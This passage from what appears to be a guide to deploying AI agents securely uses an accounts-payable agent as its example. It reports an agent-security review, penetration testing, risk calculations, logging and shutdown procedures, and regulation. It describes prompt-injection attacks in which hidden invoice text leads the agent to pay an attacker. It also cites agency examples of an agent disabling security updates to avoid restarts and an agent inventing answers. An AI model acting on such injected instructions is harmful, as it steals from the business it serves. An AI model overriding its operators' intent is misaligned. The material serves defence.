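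### The review of 100 production agents

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) is the original report of the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review of 100 commercial and publicly available agents in the second quarter of 2026. The review scored each agent on public evidence, which Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls* lists as suppliers' documents, published vulnerabilities and independent research. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), a June 2026 story based on the review, reported that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document", but the review did not test the agents with hostile documents.

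The 11% are agents that scored high for both their defences and the number of ways an attacker could reach them. Another 33% had strong defences and fewer ways in. By the review's standard, 44% of the agents were therefore well defended, but the headline left out the less exposed ones.

The "single hostile document" claim comes from a different finding, that 98% of the agents had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Neelou and colleagues infer that one document could take over nearly any of them. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) says more carefully that the agents carry the conditions for such a takeover. The trifecta shows that a path exists, but testers can only find out how often a model would follow the document's instructions by attacking it.

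The scores also depend on what suppliers publish. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, each of five kinds of defence earns up to three points, and an agent needs 7 of the 15 to count as well defended. A defence that only the supplier has documented earns at most two points, and one with no evidence earns none. This is a reasonable way to treat unsupported claims, but an agent with good but undocumented defences would score badly. Only 17% of the points awarded in the review were backed by public evidence.

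Each score describes the agent's default settings, so turning on an optional sandbox may make an agent safer than its score suggests, and adding a payment connector may make it less safe. Neelou and colleagues advise customers to score an agent twice, once as the supplier ships it and once as the company has configured it, and to repeat both scores after every major release. Adversa AI, which leads the review, works in AI security and so gains when customers worry about their agents, although press coverage called the review independent. The company does publish its scoring rules in full.

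AIRQ is more useful for deciding what to test than as a test result. If an agent scores badly on controls over what it sends out, testers know to test its emails, links and images first.

### Buying a penetration test

Many companies will hire specialists to run a penetration test, in which they attack the system with permission, within an agreed scope and period. The specialists usually deliver a report that lists each weakness, how serious it is, and how to reproduce and fix it. Some contracts include a second test to check the fixes.

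For an agent, the customer should also ask for the number of tries on each attack path, the logs of tool calls, and the exact versions and settings tested. Without the number of tries, "we found no injection vulnerabilities" could describe ten attempts or a thousand. A finding should stay open until the testers have repeated the attack several times without success. For many findings, the available fix is to tighten a permission or change a tool.

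A test can be worthless if its scope is too narrow. If the contract covers only the agent's chat window, the testers may spend a week getting it to say offensive things without testing how it handles an invoice. Testing the agent without its tools has a similar weakness, because it can't make payments. The testers might see the model accept a new account number, but they wouldn't learn whether the payment tool would have rejected it.

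Another mistake is to test the model instead of the deployment. Reflection says its own hacking test scores depend as much on the surrounding software as on the model, and that better software could raise them considerably. The same applies to defence, since tools with strict limits can make an agent much safer than its model alone.

Some testers run only a published list of attacks. This is cheap and catches serious neglect, but the supplier may have trained the model to resist those same attacks. The customer should ask for attacks written for its own agent, and for the testers to have time to revise any that fail. Giving the testers the map of sources and sinks also helps, because they have only a week to learn what a criminal can spend months working out.

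Test reports can also count an alarm as a success when the attack still goes through. Neelou and colleagues recommend recording a failure when a control detects an attack but doesn't block it. If the filter flags the false invoice and the agent still queues the £4,180 payment, the testers should record a successful attack, unless the clerk who receives the alert can reliably stop the payment before the evening bank run. The testers can check this by sending the invoice late in the afternoon and timing the clerk's response.

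## Deciding whether to deploy, and watching the agent afterwards

By the end of testing, the kitchen-equipment company knows which attacks its controls stopped and which attack paths it couldn't close. Someone then has to decide whether the company can accept the residual risk, which is the risk left with all the controls in place. By David C's test, a system whose security can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. If the system fails the test, the company can reduce what the agent does and assess the risk again.

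### What six security agencies advise

The most direct official advice is ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They describe five categories of risk:

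| Category | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because software checks a permission only at start-up | A customer-support agent keeps relying on an old authorisation after an attacker has taken over one of its components |
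| Behaviour | The agent does something nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents an answer and the next treats it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one made the mistake |

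The procurement agent closely resembles the accounts-payable agent. To save effort, its owners gave it broad access to finance, email and contracts, and they reviewed that access only at launch. The logs looked normal during the attack because the payments came from a trusted account.

The agencies make more than 100 recommendations, one of which is to filter for prompt injection. They list such filters among controls on inputs, which they say can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Far more of the advice concerns permissions, isolation, monitoring and human approval.

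### Whether the advice is too strict

Illumio's survey suggested that many companies already use agents for more than this. PwC's *The rise — and risks — of agentic AI* reports that 38% of respondents to its survey trusted agents with data analysis and 20% trusted them with financial transactions. The 20% may not actually let agents make payments, but they were at least open to a use that the agencies advise against.

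The guidance is also inconsistent about whether agents should do only low-risk work. The agencies note at the start that agents already support essential work in defence and critical infrastructure. They later recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. In the conclusion, they advise "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that organisations may later move on to riskier ones. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't set a threshold for low risk.

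The best argument that the rule is too strict is that a task's name is a poor guide to its danger. The accounts-payable agent handles bank details and moves money, so it fails on both counts. But if its payment tool pays only the accounts on record, and only what an order allows, a hostile invoice can do little through that tool except get a supplier paid early, and false invoices can deceive a human clerk too. Cline's bot had the apparently harmless job of sorting public problem reports, but an attacker probably used it to reach the company's software releases.

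The agencies have good reasons for caution, though. Their readers include organisations that run critical infrastructure, where one failure can harm many people. They also tie their advice to the current state of security practices, testing methods and standards, which they consider immature. Making an exception for a well-restricted agent requires knowing what it can do, and many companies don't have an inventory. The rule is therefore a sensible default for a company that can't show what the worst outcome would be, but it is too strict for one that has mapped its agent's actions, limited them in software and tested the limits.

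### Putting a figure on the residual risk

A rough calculation can help a company decide whether it could tolerate the risk. Take an invented company in the euro area that receives one hostile invoice a day, or 365 a year. Its filter lets 5% of them through, and 2% of those make the agent pay the attacker. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

365 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.365.

If the payment tool caps each payment at €500, the expected loss is about €183 a year, compared with €18,250 if each stolen payment is €50,000.

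The expected loss of €18,250 a year is an average, and the actual loss in any one year will differ from it. If the attacks are independent, the company has a 69% chance of losing nothing in a given year, but at €50,000 a payment, it would lose €100,000 or more in about one year in twenty. A company that couldn't survive such a year should refuse the deployment, even if the agent saves it far more than the expected loss.

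### When one attack defeats both layers

The company can multiply 5% by 2% if it measured the 2% on invoices that had already passed the filter. But the two figures often come from separate tests, such as a filter supplier's report and a model developer's system card. The 2% is then a share of all hostile invoices, and multiplying is correct only if the invoices that get past the filter are no more or less likely than the others to deceive the model.

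The model's failures and the filter's are probably related, for the same reason that two filters tend to miss the same attacks. In the worst case, every invoice that would deceive the model also passes the filter, so the filter prevents no thefts and 2% of hostile invoices succeed. That is 7.3 thefts a year, twenty times as many as multiplying the two failure rates predicts.

The percentages also stop applying when an attacker adapts. Someone who has practised on a similar agent might succeed with half of the invoices they send. The figure of half is an assumption, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment an attacker got past both the filter and the model in 60% of tasks within eight tries.

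| Assumption | Successful attacks a year | Loss at €500 a payment | Loss at €50,000 a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter passes 5%, and 2% of those succeed | 0.365 | €183 | €18,250 |
| 2% of all attacks deceive the model, and all of these pass the filter | 7.3 | €3,650 | €365,000 |
| An adaptive attacker succeeds half the time | 182.5 | €91,250 | About €9.1 million |
| The same attacker, but the company stops the agent after 30 days | 15 | €7,500 | €750,000 |

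The third row is accurate only if nobody notices a theft every other day for a year, which is unlikely because unpaid suppliers would complain. The fourth row is more realistic. Losing €7,500 would be unpleasant for most companies, while losing €750,000 could close a small one.

Attackers are also getting faster. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 1 December, reports numerous US incidents in which intruders used AI agents to attack more organisations in more ways. These intruders broke into networks rather than sending hostile invoices, but the incidents suggest that it is becoming easier to make many attempts.

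A second model has the same weakness as a filter. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. If those agents run on the same model and read the same invoice, the faint passage may mislead all of them. Persuasive wording has no effect on a cap enforced by the payment tool, though the cap can fail in other ways, such as through a programming error.

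The company should base its decision mainly on the size of each payment and how quickly it can stop the agent, because it controls both. It doesn't know how many hostile invoices will arrive or how skilled the attacker will be.

### Widening the agent's freedom in steps

The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation gradually gives an agent more access and autonomy and takes them back after failures. At the kitchen-equipment company, the agent could start by matching invoices to orders while a clerk makes the payments. It could then pay existing suppliers up to £500, and later up to the amount of the order.

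Before moving the agent to each new stage, the company should repeat its attack tests with the new permissions, recalculate the possible loss and rehearse stopping the agent. A few months without incidents aren't enough evidence that the agent is ready. The company should also decide in advance what will move the agent back a stage, such as a single payment that nobody can explain, because that decision is harder to make fairly once the finance department depends on the agent.

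Some agents approved for low-risk tasks could move to riskier ones without anyone deciding that they should, so the guidance recommends controls to prevent this. It also recommends checking authorisation at every request. If the head of finance lowers the payment limit at noon, a run that began at 11:55 should then have to obey the new limit.

### What to log

David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. For the accounts-payable agent, a useful record of each run would contain:

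- the email and the text that the extraction tool returned, including any text too faint to see on the page
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- the account number in the payment request, beside the one in the supplier's record at that moment
- anything the agent read from its notes or wrote to them
- the versions of the model, instructions and connectors
- any approval, with the person's name and what the screen showed them.

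The third item matters most because the run that paid the attacker differed from a normal one only in the account number. A short program could compare the two account numbers for every queued payment before the evening bank run.

The agent must not be able to change this record. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend comparing an agent's reports with the system's own logs. The bank's list of outgoing payments is better evidence than the agent's summary of what it paid.

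The agencies warn that full logs are large and repetitive, which makes the important entries hard to find. The logs also contain bank details and prices, which a thief who gets into them may be able to steal without compromising the agent. The company should restrict who can read the logs, remove passwords and keys from them, and keep the bulky text for a shorter time than the record of actions.

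### Failed tool calls that suggest probing

Failed tool calls can reveal an attack early, as David C argues, but many failures are innocent. A database may be slow, or a model may fill in a field wrongly. For the accounts-payable agent, these refused actions deserve attention:

| Refused action | Innocent explanation | What makes an attack more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an account that isn't on record | The supplier has changed banks | The number came from hidden text, or two suppliers' invoices give the same new account |
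| Use of a tool or file that the agent has no permission for | A model error, or a recent change to a connector | It happens repeatedly after documents from one sender |
| Connection to an unlisted web address | An invoice contains a private download link | The address contains prices, names or other internal data |
| Change to a payment limit | None, because the agent's task never requires it | A single attempt is enough |

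Strict limits make monitoring easier because they cause attacks to fail visibly. A payment tool that accepts any account produces no error when the agent pays a thief. If the tool accepts only accounts on record, it refuses the payment, and the log records which invoice came before the refusal.

Alerts need a fast response. The agencies recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. The company could send an invoice to a clerk if its payment is refused, but stop all payments after an attempt to change a limit until someone has investigated. If every refusal stopped the agent, an attacker could shut down the company's payments just by sending bad invoices.

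An attacker who has practised elsewhere may succeed on the first try and leave no failed attempts, so the company also needs to check successful payments and take complaints from unpaid suppliers seriously. In the example, the packaging firm's real invoice arrives a few days after the false one, when the order already shows as paid. A clerk who sees this should suspect theft rather than assume the invoice is a duplicate.

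### Stopping the agent and undoing its actions

A company should write its procedure for stopping an agent before launch and practise it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, along with regular drills. NIST is the US government's standards institute, and "super intelligence" is the document's term for advanced AI. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. For the accounts-payable agent, the procedure might be:

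1. Hold the evening bank run, so that no more money leaves.
2. Switch off whatever starts the agent, and end any runs in progress, including those of agents it has started.
3. Revoke its credentials in the mailbox, the supplier database, the document store and the payment system.
4. Save the logs, the emails and the agent's notes before anyone cleans them up.
5. Go through the log of tool calls and reverse each harmful action.
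6. Close the path the attacker used, test it again, and restart the agent with less freedom than before.

The third step is easy to do badly because deleting the agent from its platform may leave its access tokens working elsewhere. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, and that companies often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Tokens that expire within minutes or hours limit the damage if the company overlooks one. Staff may also hesitate to revoke a login shared with an employee, which is another reason to give the agent its own account.

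The company should add a delay before actions that are hard to reverse. It can't recall an email or a downloaded copy of a contract, and once a payment has been sent, it depends on the banks to get the money back. It can cancel a queued payment, restore a supplier's record from a backup, delete a false note and withdraw a link to a shared contract. The evening bank run already delays payments, which gives staff several hours to cancel one queued in the morning. Instant payments would remove that delay.

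Companies that copy the US practices should check the definitions. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. Under a footnote to the definition, actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, so prompt injection isn't treated as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that renewed a subscription without permission could fall under the definition, but a theft caused by the injected instructions in the faint passage would not. Companies should count both in their own alarms.

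### Who is accountable

The head of finance owns the accounts-payable agent and so should sign the decision to deploy it. The record can be one page, and should list the attack paths that remain open, the largest loss the agent could cause before someone stops it, the conditions of the approval and the date of the next review. David C says that risk owners need to understand that no product can fully remove the risk, and signing a page that states the largest possible loss makes that hard to overlook.

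Accountability also requires evidence of who did what. NIST reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, which makes the agent's actions look like theirs. For example, if an agent uses a clerk's login to pay a thief, the log will show the payment as the clerk's.

Before blaming the person who clicked "approve", a company should check how many requests it sent them. NIST compares constant approval requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until a tired user accepts one. The six agencies want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The people who make that decision share responsibility for the result.

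The division of responsibility between supplier and customer is less settled. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. For now, a company has to settle much of this in its contract, which should state who bears the loss from a misdirected payment, how soon the supplier must report a flaw and whether it must hand over logs after an incident.

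### What the standards bodies have published

Most of NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage, and none of it binds an ordinary company:

- NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asks basic questions such as how a company might identify its agents.
- In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December.
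- NIST still plans to update its general guidelines on responding to security incidents to cover AI.

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury expects that it may influence what customers demand from suppliers and, in regulated industries, what supervisors expect.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is further along and has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, first as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then as a European standard, EN 304 223. David C aligned his advice on secure design and monitoring with the specification. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it, but a customer can ask a supplier which of the standard's requirements the agent meets.

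### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, and describes this view as preliminary. The Act can also reach companies outside the EU if people inside it use the AI's output. The EU postponed several deadlines in July 2026. These are the current dates according to European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

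| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment |
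| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

*Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, adds that high-risk systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. It attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards, without which companies couldn't know how to demonstrate compliance.

An agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the listed areas include biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not paying bills. An agent that scores job applicants' CVs would probably be covered from December 2027.

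The transparency rules may already apply to the accounts-payable agent because it emails people at suppliers. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that the provider must design such a system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A company that builds its own agent may be the provider. Complying with this duty does not prevent prompt injection or limit which account numbers the payment tool accepts.

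High-risk agents will face more demanding rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's first task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. A company that has mapped its sources and sinks has already done much of that work. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace, which is another reason to record the version of every component.

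Banks and other financial firms also answer to their own supervisors. According to Cooley, national authorities keep primary responsibility for enforcing the AI Act at financial institutions. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to manage the risks of their IT systems and suppliers, whether or not those systems use AI. The kitchen-equipment company isn't subject to these rules, but its bank is, and the bank may ask how an agent came to send it payment instructions.
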